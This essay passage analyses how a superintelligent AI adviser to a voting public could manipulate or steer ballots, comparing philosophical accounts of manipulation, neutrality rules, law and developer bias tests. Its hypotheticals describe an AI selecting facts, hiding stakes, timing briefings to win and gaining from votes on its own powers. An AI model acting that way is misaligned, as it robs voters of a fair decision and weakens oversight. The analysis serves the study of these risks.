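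The usual objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that plenty of manipulation happens in the open. A child who nags for ice cream and teenagers who push a friend to smoke hide nothing. Some writers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. Radim Bělohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that they use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. The nagging child is a problem for these views too, since everybody knows what he wants. But an AI adviser is easier to mistake for a neutral party than a nagging child is, so hidden intentions matter more in its case.

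### Tricks

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), Robert Goodin proposed that influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against the person's "putative will", which is what she would have chosen without it. The putative will is the no-system baseline for a single person, and it is just as hard to establish.

The false claim meets both conditions. The selected facts meet them if an omission can deceive, and here it probably does. Someone who asks an adviser for the relevant facts assumes the answer includes the important ones, so leaving some out gives her a false belief about what the evidence shows. The fair briefing also changes what she would have chosen, but it deceives nobody, so it isn't manipulation by Goodin's test.

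According to the philosopher Claudia Mills, a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. The manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason is as useful as a good one if it works. Noggle widened the idea in 1996 to include faulty patterns of attention. On that view, the selected facts would be a trick even if the woman believed nothing false, because they make her give the one successful trial more attention than it deserves.

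These accounts differ on whether a reason must be bad in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. Mills goes by the manipulator's opinion, so a system that sincerely believed in the imaginary drug trial would be mistaken but not manipulative. Others, including Jason Hanna, think the reason must actually be bad. Noggle adds a difficulty for politics, where dozens of people may work on a single advertisement and disagree about its argument. To apply Mills's test to an AI system, investigators would first have to establish what it believes.

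Keith Dowding set out conditions under which persuasion is definitely not manipulative. The persuader must offer the same reasons that convinced him, and he must want to find the truth or reach agreement, which means being willing to change his own mind. If he appeals to an emotion, he must feel it himself, for the same reasons.

A system that favors research because paying out grants is easier than building embankments would fail these conditions whenever it talked about dementia. Her father's illness is a good reason for the woman to vote for research, but it isn't the system's reason for favoring it. The fair briefing would also fail unless it mentioned what the system stood to gain. Failing the conditions doesn't prove manipulation, because Dowding claimed only that meeting them rules it out. But they suggest that voters could reasonably demand that an adviser disclose any stake in the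 result.

### Pressure, and changing the ballot itself

Manipulation can also work without any trick. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on medical consent in 1986, described a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset if he refuses. Nobody has persuaded him that he needs the drug or forced him to take it. The three placed manipulation between persuasion and force.

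None of the three messages puts pressure on the woman, but an adviser could easily do so. If she talks to the system every evening, she might change her vote to avoid disappointing it. The system could also mention that building the defences will leave it less time to help with her father's care. Even if this is true, it would pressure her to vote against them.

A system that drafts the ballot can change the result without changing anyone's mind. The political scientist William Riker studied tactics that win by changing the choices on offer, such as rearranging the order of votes or dividing the other side. Suppose voters are choosing between flood defences and research, and the system replaces "flood defences" with two rival plans, one for embankments and one for pumps. If supporters of flood defences split 2.6 million to 2.5 million between the plans, research wins with 4.9 million votes,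 although 5.1 million voters still prefer flood defences.

Riker saw nothing wrong with such tactics. In one of his cases, the chairman of a flying club arranges a series of votes so that the club leases the planes he wants. Riker defends this by arguing that no order of voting would have been neutral. Noggle objects that some arrangements are less legitimate than others, even where none is uniquely correct.

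An adviser can't avoid influencing voters, but that doesn't excuse influence that it aims at a result. People defend nudges, which are small changes to the way a choice appears that make one option more likely, on the similar ground that some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, so they argue that she may choose the order that leads to the better decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry responds by comparing this to a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another but still aren't entitled to shove a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

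### Influence that ignores reasons

The concepts of disguise and intention fit people better than software. Suppose an algorithm tests many versions of a website and keeps those that lead more people to vote for a certain candidate. Some of the versions it keeps may work by misleading people, although nobody designed them to. Philosophers who think manipulation requires intention could say that the algorithm does not manipulate anyone, or that it does something similar to manipulation. Others do not require intention, or blame the designers for taking too little care.

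Michael Klenk's account of manipulation can be applied to an algorithm without guessing at its mental states. He argues that manipulating people means influencing them without regard to whether the method reveals reasons to them. A manipulator may have no wish to mislead, and may even tell the truth when that works. Training an AI on approval would probably produce something close to this, since the score goes up whether a reply persuades people with good reasons or bad ones.

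The drawback of Klenk's account, as with steering, is that whether a message is manipulative depends on why the system chose its words, which a reader can't tell from the message.

### A fair briefing with a predicted result

The main accounts give different verdicts on the three messages.

| What makes influence manipulative | False claim | Selected facts | Fair briefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
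| It skips reasoning altogether | No | No | No |
| It interferes with responding to reasons (Renzo) | Yes | Yes | No |
| People can't easily see it (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if the missing facts are hard to find | No |
| It hides its purpose (Bělohrad, Whitfield) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the system wanted the votes and hid this |
| It deceives people into a different choice (Goodin) | Yes | Yes, if omission can deceive | No |
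| It puts pressure on people | No | No | No |
| It disregards whether people get reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the system chose it only because it would win |

The prediction alone can't make the fair briefing manipulative. A doctor may know her patient well enough to be certain that he will stop smoking once he sees his scan, and nobody would accuse her of manipulating him by showing it. A superintelligence might be able to predict the effect of nearly everything it said, so if foresight made information manipulative, it could almost never inform anyone.

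Whether a briefing informs or manipulates voters depends on whether the system's prediction of its effect influenced the decision to publish it. Suppose one system publishes a full briefing before every ballot, whatever effect it expects, and another publishes one only when it expects the briefing to help the project that is easier for it to carry out. In any month when both publish, voters read the same text, but only the second system's decision depended on the expected effect.

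The difference would show up over time. If full information helped the easier project in half of the 120 ballots held over ten years, the second system would publish 60 excellent briefings and little before the other 60 votes. Each briefing would pass any inspection, but the system would still be selecting what voters learn, by choosing which ballots to explain rather than which facts to include. An inspector would have to look at the ballots it left unexplained as well as the briefings it published.

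Publishing every month would still leave the system some freedom to steer. The two campaigns might approve any of a thousand drafts that differ in order and emphasis. If the drafts' effects ranged from 150,000 extra votes for research to 50,000 extra votes for the defences, the system could choose the result by picking a draft that everybody considered fair. On Renzo's account, the woman has no complaint, because any of the drafts would have helped her respond to her reasons. Whitfield could call it manipulation, because steering through a fair briefing is very easy to deny.

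Renzo's verdict seems right for the individual voter, who got good information and used it well. The electorate still has a complaint, because the system decided a close vote. This is a reason to distinguish steering from manipulation, since a system can steer an election without wronging any individual voter the way a liar would.

Some philosophers, including Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any definition covers everything people call manipulation. Cohen argues that cases blend into one another without a clear boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is better to name the specific feature that troubles people and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. Her advice suits this ballot, because voters could agree to forbid false claims and undisclosed stakes without first agreeing on a theory of manipulation.

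### Educating voters between elections

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge described a human version of the problem in *Rethinking Representation* (2003). Besides the familiar form of representation, in which politicians keep the promises they made at the last election, she identified others, including anticipatory representation, in which politicians try to please the voters they will face at the next one. Those voters' opinions can change in the meantime, and politicians can help change them.

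Mansbridge therefore separated educating voters from manipulating them. Roughly, education uses arguments on the merits and serves voters' interests, while manipulation uses other means and works against their interests. The fair briefing looks like education and the false claim like manipulation. The selected facts are harder to classify. Each fact bears on the merits, but the system didn't choose them on the merits, and research may or may not be in the woman's interests. Classifying them requires someone to say what her interests are, and no neutral authority can do that when the choice is between her father's illness and her street's flood risk.

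She also argued that the standards for this kind of representation apply to the whole system, not only to one politician's dealings with one voter. A one-sided speech does little harm if opponents answer it the same evening. When the superintelligence is the only adviser, nobody answers it, so messages that would be harmless in an ordinary campaign could leave voters badly informed.

### Taking part in the change

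Mansbridge's test depends on knowing people's interests. Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, looks instead at how far people take part in changing their own values. Her essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* starts from the premise that human values are malleable, and that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not. One of her examples is a man who finds jazz boring but suspects he may be missing something. If he learned to enjoy it through his own efforts, few people would object.

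Ammann argues in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* that value change is illegitimate when obstacles stop a person from determining its course and correcting it. The false claim creates such an obstacle, since the woman can't correct an error she has no way of noticing. If the system gives her selected facts instead, much depends on how it responds when she asks whether there is anything else she should know. She can still change course if it tells her about the four failed drugs, but not if it changes the subject.

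The fair briefing does well on this test because a voter can question and reject it. The test gives no special weight to the system's motives, so the system that publishes only helpful briefings would also pass each time it published one. Ammann's criterion protects a voter's control over her own mind better than it protects the vote.

She also warns that preventing legitimate change is a harm. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, and they need room to find out. A system that kept everyone at the no-system baseline by withholding the fair briefing would stop many people from changing their minds for good reasons.

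The blocking can be accidental. Ammann borrows the idea of value collapse from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argued that once people express a value as a simple measure, they stop noticing what the measure leaves out. Students who watch their grades may lose sight of curiosity. Suppose the system scored every project by the years of healthy life it would add for each million spent. Even if the figures were accurate, after a few dozen ballots voters might no longer think to ask whether the people of a flooded village would ever be reunited. This would not clearly be wrong under any of the accounts in the table, since the system misled nobody, hid nothing and pressured no one.

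It makes little difference here whether people's deepest values change or only their opinions about how to achieve them. A vote between embankments and laboratories is mostly about means, and the system can influence opinions about means.

### Would she accept the change if she knew how it happened?

Voters could also judge the influence for themselves afterward. The philosopher John Christman holds that a preference is, roughly, a person's own if she would not reject it after reflecting, without distortion, on how she came to have it. James Fishkin, who writes about deliberative democracy, similarly counts a message as manipulative when it changes someone's views in a way that she "would not accept" if she thought about it under good conditions.

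The woman would presumably take back her vote if she learned that the drug trial never happened. If she learned that the facts had been selected, she might be angry but still prefer research, because her father's illness matters more to her than five trials. She would then accept the preference but reject the way it came about, so the test has to specify which of the two she must accept. She would probably accept the fair briefing even after hearing that the system had predicted her vote.

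The test weakens when the system has also shaped the standards people judge by. Suppose the facts it selects change 200,000 votes, and 120,000 of those voters, told exactly what happened, say they would not have accepted it. Now suppose the system had spent the previous ten years convincing voters that a good adviser spares people the details, and only 20,000 object. Its influence is deeper, but it passes the test more easily. Similarly, the conspiracy theorist in Carroll and colleagues' example, who was converted by a recommender, would be content with how he came to his beliefs.

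Christman's condition that reflection be undistorted is meant to exclude such cases. But to apply it, somebody has to decide which influences distort reflection and which improve it, and that is the original question. The condition is also hard to apply in practice, because few voters could reconstruct how their opinion of ageing research developed. They would have to ask, and the best-informed source would be the system itself.

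Researchers who study real conversations with chatbots already have to apply a similar test. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how using AI models can leave people less in control, includes instructions for telling distorted values from values that a user has genuinely developed. Signs of distortion include a user who later feels "talked into" a moral position, or who adopts the AI's moral view wholesale and later rejects it. Regret counts only if the user connects it to something the AI said or did. If that connection is missing or unclear, the label has to be "Unknown" or "No".

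This is a sensible precaution, because people regret things for many reasons. But the count omits anyone who never notices the influence, and people often underestimate how much they are influenced. A more skilful persuader could therefore look better on that count because fewer people would notice its influence.

People from another country, with other sources of information, could help by judging whether they would accept such methods. Voters could also write down in advance which kinds of persuasion they would tolerate and hold the system to that list. This would stop the system from loosening the standards later, but to improve them, voters would need a way to amend the list without the system's influence.

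### Manipulating people for their own good

Suppose the system is right that research would save far more lives than the defences. Would that justify the selected facts?

Most philosophers don't think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. One view is that manipulation always counts against an action, but saving many lives can outweigh it. On this view, the interrogator should still use an honest method if he has one that would work. Another view is that manipulation is only presumed wrong, and sometimes nothing is wrong with it at all, as when a footballer tricks a goalkeeper into going the wrong way.

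The system can inform voters honestly by publishing the fair briefing. If that would be enough for research to win, the system doesn't need to select facts. Otherwise, voters who had all the evidence would choose the defences, and the system would be overruling them. The excuse for selecting facts is strongest when people would choose research if they read the briefing but won't read it, though even then the system could write a shorter fair briefing.

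Good intentions don't remove the problem, because people object to manipulation even when it benefits them. Renzo explains this by saying that a manipulator turns a person's own reasoning into a tool for the manipulator's ends, even when the end is her happiness. Sarah Buss disagrees that autonomy is the issue, since the target still makes her own choice and people often value manipulation, as in courtship. Patricia Greenspan thinks manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which vary. This may explain why manipulating voters feels different from courtship. A couple in love may half expect to charm each other into things, but voters consult an adviser to find out what is true, and under popular command they are also supposed to give it orders.

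Manipulating an electorate raises another problem, because governments that rely on the consent of the governed need that consent to be the voters' own. Noggle describes the worry that a government which manipulates the public shapes the opinion that is supposed to make it legitimate. Fishkin calls this distorting the public will. Assaf Sharon goes further, arguing that the judgements of manipulated people "express no independent will". If he is right, a vote that the system won with selected facts gives it no authority to fund the research, however many lives the research saves, and the system would be acting only on its own judgement.

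That goes too far if it applies to every one-sided argument, because campaigns are full of them. Nathaniel Klemp argues that strategic persuasion has a legitimate place in politics, even though it falls short of ideal discussion. Everyone knows that a campaign poster for flood defences is one-sided. The selected facts would be much less objectionable under the heading "The case for ageing research". They do more damage when they come from an adviser that voters believe is giving them the whole picture.

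Fishkin's remedy is more deliberation, with citizens hearing the arguments and discussing them properly. Sharon replies that manipulation may already have warped the opinions people bring to the discussion, and that the discussion gives manipulators another opportunity. Both objections are stronger if the superintelligence has advised the participants for years and also writes their briefing papers.

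### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some forms of manipulation by AI. It covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

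Because the Act uses the phrase "objective or effect", regulators need not prove that distorting anyone's behaviour was a system's aim, which avoids some of the trouble philosophers have with intention. Under the Act's preamble, regulators also need not show an intention to cause harm.

The false claim is clearly a deceptive technique that impairs informed decisions, but a prosecutor might struggle to show significant harm. The preamble mentions health and financial interests in particular. A voter who backs the wrong project loses almost nothing herself, and the harm to others may come only years later, when a town floods that embankments would have protected. Depriving a democracy of a fair vote is a serious harm, but it isn't obviously the kind the drafters had in mind.

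It is even less clear whether the ban covers the selected facts. The article does not define "manipulative", so a court would have to choose between accounts of manipulation like those in the table. It would also have to estimate what people would have decided without the system, since the ban covers only decisions they would not otherwise have taken.

A test that looks for an appreciable effect on people's decisions could also miss a small influence that matters only because it reaches so many people. The selected facts need to change only about one vote in a hundred to decide the ballot, and they may barely impair any one person's judgement.

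The article would not cover the fair briefing, and it shouldn't. It also would not cover the practice of publishing fair briefings only when they help one side, because each briefing leaves voters better informed. Another part of the Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote, and it places duties on their developers without banning the systems. A general adviser could fall outside this category too, since its developers would say, perhaps sincerely, that they intended it only to answer questions.

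## Can the system be held to political neutrality?

Voters who can't agree on what counts as manipulation could make the simpler demand that the system not favour a side on ballot questions. This neutrality rule would also cover honest but selective briefings, which the EU's ban does not. Some governments already follow similar rules when they inform voters, and AI developers have written their own. But a system can avoid favouring a side in at least four ways, and these conflict when the evidence is stronger on one side.

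### Four meanings of neutral

Suppose twenty independent teams have compared how many lives flood defences and ageing research would save for the same money. Sixteen find that research would save more, and four find that flood defences would. Few voters have heard of these studies, and without the system, flood defences would win a vote by 5.1 million to 4.9 million. Every voter now asks the system for a neutral briefing, and the system could interpret "neutral" in four ways.

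- It can give no verdict. It describes all twenty studies and leaves voters to draw their own conclusion.
- It can give each side equal space, with 200 words for the defences and 200 for research.
- It can weight the briefing by the evidence. It tells voters that the teams split sixteen to four and spends most of its words on why.
- It can aim for an equal effect on each side's support, choosing its words so that as many people move towards the defences as towards research.

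The table shows how the vote might go under each one. The numbers of people who switch are invented, but any similar numbers would lead to the same conclusion.

| Briefing | Net switch to research | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No verdict | 110,000 | Research wins by 5.01 million to 4.99 million |
| Equal space | 60,000 | Defences win by 5.04 million to 4.96 million |
| Weighted by the evidence | 240,000 | Research wins by 5.14 million to 4.86 million |
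| Equal effect | 0 | Defences win by 5.1 million to 4.9 million |

Whoever defines neutrality may therefore choose the result. If the law required only "neutrality", the system could pick a different meaning each month to suit the option it preferred, and defend every briefing as neutral.

Equal space is the easiest meaning of neutrality to enforce, because anyone can count words. But it makes a question look evenly balanced even when sixteen out of twenty teams agree. It also works poorly when there is more to report about one side. According to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, a West Virginia voter recently asked ChatGPT about immigration in his Senate race. The chatbot listed the sitting senator's record on border policy but avoided guessing at the views of her opponent, who had published less on the subject. Equal space would have required padding the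 opponent's section or cutting the senator's.

Equal effect is the strangest of the four, because it penalises good arguments. To keep support level, the system would have to hold back some of the evidence for research or find extra material for the defences. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, rejects this aim, arguing that better facts and arguments should persuade people. It compares the idea to penalising a robot for any change to its surroundings, which would make the robot also resist changes made by nature or other people. Similarly, if a seventeenth team published a finding in favour of research, a system bound to equal effect would have to cancel out the finding's effect on support.

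Weighting by the evidence avoids these problems when the question is factual, but the evidence can contain hidden value judgements. Suppose research would save 900 lives thirty years from now, and the defences would save 300 lives five years from now. If all lives count equally, research is better. Many economists discount future benefits, and at 5 per cent a year the 900 lives count as about 208 and the 300 as about 235, so the defences are better. At 3 per cent, research is better. Sixteen teams might agree that research is better only because they all used a low rate.

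A sensible norm would probably combine these meanings of neutrality. The system would follow the evidence on facts, such as how often the town floods, and take no position on values, such as how much a future life should count. But it would have to classify each question as one of fact or value, and few readers would notice if it presented a value judgment, such as the choice of a 3 per cent discount rate, as a fact.

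### The argument that neutrality is impossible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Jillian Fisher, who also led the experiments with secretly biased chatbots, argues with Appel and other colleagues that no AI system can be fully neutral. They give several reasons, some stronger than others.

Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so it already takes a position. This is only a weak objection to requiring it of the system, because Fisher and colleagues accept that a narrower neutrality may be possible for people who share those values, and citizens who settle their disputes by voting presumably share many of them.

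Another objection is that the political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderates hold a political position too. A system that recommended splitting the surplus between the two projects would be backing a third option. That objection counts against compromise verdicts, but a system that gives no verdict doesn't have to place itself on the spectrum. They argue that inaction isn't neutral either, because it favours whichever side is already stronger, which in the ballot is the defences.

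Their most serious reason is that outsiders can't reliably check for neutrality, whether it means neutral consequences or neutral intentions. They can't be sure what would have happened without the system's influence, and they can't see its intentions. Both problems are worse for a superintelligence that nearly everyone consults, since there would be almost no unexposed voters to compare with and no reliable way to read its motives.

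They also give technical reasons. Models learn from slanted text and slanted human ratings. Their replies vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular conversation. Only the average matters much for the result of a vote, because random slants in ten million replies would nearly cancel out.

Fisher and colleagues conclude that neutrality comes in degrees, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single reply, in which the system can refuse to answer, sidestep the question, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias. Three apply to a system's behaviour as a whole. The last, which a later section considers, relies on having many different systems. They rate each method on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control it leaves the user, and every method fails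 on at least one of these.

A neutral answer is hard to give even when a model sidesteps a political question. If someone asks what share of the budget should go to schools, a model could answer that schools currently get 30 per cent. The figure may be accurate, but Fisher and colleagues point out that readers may take it as an endorsement of current spending.

Uniform neutrality, giving the same answer whoever is asking, has the best ratings and fails only on user control. It has another advantage for popular command that Fisher and colleagues don't discuss. In the models of voter persuasion described earlier, an adviser was most dangerous when it could tell different voters different things in private. If everybody who asked the same question got the same answer, private advice would work more like a public broadcast. The disadvantage is that people like the woman whose father has dementia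 would get a briefing written for the average voter.

The opposite method, reflective neutrality, adapts to each user's bias, so a supporter of the defences gets help in thinking like one. Chatbots tend to do this anyway. Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes how they adjust their answers to match what people seem to believe, and how users like chatbots that share their politics even though they learn less from them.

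The labelling methods do not remove a system's influence. Fisher and colleagues suggest a political "nutrition label" that would describe a system's leanings on economic and social questions and the sources of its bias. They concede that people who know about a bias still move towards it, as also happened in the experiment with warnings about ChatGPT.

They also tested models on 3,000 prompts asking for political opinions. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side 20.8 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the opposite mistake of staying neutral on rights from the UN's Universal Declaration, giving a balanced survey of opinions 68.8 per cent of the time and avoiding the question another 16.7 per cent. Few people would call it neutral to present the case for and against slavery. These models are now well out of date. GPT-4o also labelled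 the responses, and two human checkers agreed with its labels only 75 per cent of the time on a small sample.

### Rules for governments that inform voters

Democracies have faced a milder form of this problem for decades, because governments know more than voters about the questions on the ballot and usually want a particular answer. Switzerland, Ireland and the United Kingdom have each handled it differently.

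Swiss law lets the government state its opinion on national ballots. Under the Federal Act on Political Rights, the government must inform voters about them continuously and keep to four principles: completeness, objectivity, transparency and proportionality. Every voter receives a booklet in which the government can recommend a vote but must also take account of the views of important minorities. When citizens have forced the vote by collecting signatures, their committee supplies its own arguments for the booklet.

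In February 2016, Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end a tax disadvantage for married couples, by 50.8 per cent to 49.2. The government had told them that the disadvantage affected about 80,000 couples in which both partners worked. In 2018 it admitted that the figure was about 454,000. In April 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result, the first time it had done so for a national vote. It reasoned that the error was serious and the result close, so voters might have decided differently with the right number. The proposal's sponsors later withdrew it, so the vote was never repeated.

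The principles would apply well to a superintelligence, and "completeness" would forbid its selective use of facts about dementia drugs. But the remedy would work poorly. The court could act because every voter had read the same booklet and the government corrected its own figure. With ten million private conversations, there would be no single text to examine, and the correct figure might exist only in the system's records. The Swiss case also took more than three years. With monthly ballots, more than three dozen other votes would have taken place by then, and the system would already have spent the money.

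In 1995 the Irish government set aside £500,000 of public money to campaign for a Yes vote in a referendum on allowing divorce. Patricia McKenna, a Green member of the European Parliament, sued, and in *McKenna v An Taoiseach* the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not spend public money on one side of a referendum, because this was unfair to citizens who disagreed. Ministers could still campaign, and the government could still pay for impartial information.

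Separating information from campaigning proved difficult. In 2012 the same court found that parts of a government booklet and website on a children's rights referendum weren't impartial, although the government had presented them as information. An independent commission set up in 1998 had to publish the arguments for and against each proposal until parliament removed that duty in 2001.

Because the attention of a publicly owned superintelligence is a public resource, the McKenna principle suggests that the system shouldn't devote more effort to persuading people of one option than of the other. But this rule covers only open campaigning, and a system that aimed at a win for research could bring it about without campaigning.

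The Irish court ruled a week before the divorce referendum, which passed by only 9,114 votes. Opponents asked the courts to overturn the result, arguing that the unlawful spending had influenced it. The Supreme Court refused in 1996 because the opponents hadn't proved that the spending had materially affected the outcome. The Swiss court had asked only whether a different outcome was possible. Under popular command, courts applying the Irish standard would almost never overturn a result, since nobody could show what voters would have thought without the system. Courts applying the Swiss standard might overturn nearly every close result.

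In the UK, the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 bars ministers, government departments and other publicly funded bodies from publishing material about the issues in a referendum during the 28 days up to the vote. The restriction doesn't cover earlier material. In April 2016, weeks before the 28-day period began, the government sent every household a leaflet arguing for staying in the European Union, at a cost of about £9.3 million.

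With a ballot every month, the British rule's 28-day restriction would almost never end. The Act also exempts material that officials supply in response to a specific request. That exemption is reasonable for a civil servant who answers a few letters, but nearly everything an AI adviser tells voters is an answer to a request. Apart from the morning news summary, the system could legally influence voters right up to polling day.

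### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The first edition, presented in *Introducing the Model Spec* in May 2024, included the default rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Read strictly, this rule is close to the equal-effect meaning of neutrality, applied to one person at a time.

The February 2025 revision forbids models from steering users towards an agenda of their own, "either directly or indirectly", according to Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints*. They also shouldn't avoid topics in a way that, across many conversations, might shut some viewpoints out of public life. This comes close to banning steering while still allowing other kinds of influence.

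OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that users and developers can override, but only with an explicit instruction, so that the mood of a conversation alone doesn't change it. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT through its own system messages, the standing instructions that accompany a user's conversation. It describes the Model Spec as a target that its models don't yet fully meet. The latest revision, dated 18 August in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), changed guidance on teenagers and false premises, among other things, but the notes list no change to the political rules.

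If the electorate commands the system and neutrality is only a default, a majority can switch it off for everyone. Suppose 5.1 million voters instruct the system to promote the defences in every conversation from now on. The other 4.9 million would then get a partisan adviser too. To prevent this, the neutrality norm would have to be protected from ordinary ballots, as constitutional rights are.

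Anthropic governs its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution, the current version of which dates from January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should offer balanced information, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on disputed political questions to itself. It should present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but remain factually accurate on sensitive topics. This approach combines three of the four meanings of neutrality and leaves out equal effect.

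Anthropic also bars Claude from creating false impressions through "technically true statements" or selective emphasis, which covers the selected facts. It asks Claude to imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and to treat its reply as a policy, which is a good habit for an adviser to a whole electorate. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn off the balanced defaults, for example in an app for debate practice.

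In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring the AI models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, as Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to ask suppliers for documents such as model descriptions and usage policies.

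The order covers only what the government buys, so it doesn't apply to the version of a chatbot that most voters use. It sensibly allows judgements that users can easily discover, since open advocacy does less harm than hidden advocacy. But it also gives "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of the ideological dogma it forbids. Supporters see this as correcting an existing slant, while opponents see it as the government writing its own side's view into the definition of neutrality. Either way, politicians who define neutrality for an AI adviser gain some influence over everyone who consults it.

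### How developers test themselves

In October 2025 OpenAI published an evaluation with about 500 questions, taken from American party platforms and other contested issues. It asked about each topic in five ways, ranging from emotionally charged conservative wording to emotionally charged liberal wording, to see whether the slant of the question affected the answer. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* notes that OpenAI never defines bias. The evaluation instead looks for behaviours such as expressing political opinions as the model's own, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering only one side.

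Anthropic released its own test the following month, with thousands of prompts covering hundreds of political stances. The test gives a model paired requests from opposite sides, such as one to argue for a policy and one to argue against it, and another AI model judges whether both got equally good help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*. KnowTechie reports scores of 89 per cent for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4.

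Both evaluations have a conflict of interest, since each company wrote the questions and used its own model as a grader. Anthropic did make its test public so that others could repeat it, and its models didn't come first. The Decoder also interprets the effort as a response to political pressure. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, places it in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke" AI.

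A more basic limitation is that paired prompts measure whether a model treats two sides alike, which is closer to giving them equal space than to weighting them by the evidence. If one voter asked for the case for research and another for the case for the defences, a model could write two equally polished essays, get a perfect score, and never mention that sixteen teams out of twenty agree. It could also pass by writing two equally inaccurate essays. The tests don't cover the system's choice of news or its factual answers, where a slant would be harder to notice.

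### What outside testers found

Independent testers have mostly checked whether chatbots get election facts right. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, asked seven chatbots real voters' questions about the 2026 midterms. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports the results for October. About 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 per cent contained an error that could lead someone to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Across all questions, 5.1 per cent of answers had at least one clear factual error.

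The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. In one case, Claude told a Michigan voter that registration deadlines were later than they were. Anthropic objected that the testers had run some tests through a direct connection for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had compared the direct connection with the ordinary website and found similar results.

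Errors like these can favour a side even if the system treats everybody identically. Suppose two million voters ask it how to vote, and the 5.9 per cent who get a misleading answer, 118,000 people, all fail to vote. If 70 per cent of the people who ask are research supporters, research loses about 83,000 votes and the defences about 35,000, yet an auditor who looked for different treatment of the two sides would find none.

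The testers also found that when people asked about attacks on a candidate, the chatbots tended to cite less trustworthy websites. Campaigns have started writing material for chatbots to repeat. A system could follow a strict rule about summarising what has been published and still favour whichever campaign published more.

NPR separately tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates in New York, with reporters posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five declined at first. When the reporters wrote that they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list of the most left-leaning candidates, Claude named one for each race. ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI also gave both liberals and conservatives lists that matched their politics, but Google's Gemini did not.

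Whether this breaks a neutrality norm depends on which norm applies. The chatbots treated left and right the same way, and who is most left-leaning is arguably a factual question. But a list with one name per race amounts to a verdict, which the same chatbots had just refused to give. A rule against verdicts seems to have little effect if a voter can get around it by saying she is short of time. An expert from the Brennan Center, a research institute that studies elections, told NPR that chatbots shouldn't recommend candidates at all.

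The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice more systematically before the national election of October 2025. It gave four chatbots the views of voters who matched particular parties and compared the advice with that of established Dutch voting guides, which match people to parties through a questionnaire. In 56 per cent of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right Party for Freedom or the left-wing alliance of GreenLeft and Labour, and for one chatbot the figure was over 80 per cent. Some parties hardly ever came first, even when the voter's views matched theirs. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

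The developers' tests would probably miss this kind of bias. A chatbot that sends left-leaning people to one large party and right-leaning people to another treats left and right the same. It disadvantages the parties in between, but a test that compares only two opposing sides leaves them out.

These auditors could also check the answers against the deadlines election offices publish and the programmes parties publish. But if the system were the country's main source on floods and medical research, auditors would often have to ask it for the correct answers.

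### Votes on the system's own powers

The monthly ballot may sometimes concern the system itself. Suppose the system completes only 70 per cent of building projects, mainly because landowners object, and voters must decide whether it may buy land without a magistrate's approval. If approval of the measure raised the completion rate to 90 per cent, a system that earns one point for each decision it completes would gain 12 more points over the next 60 building projects.

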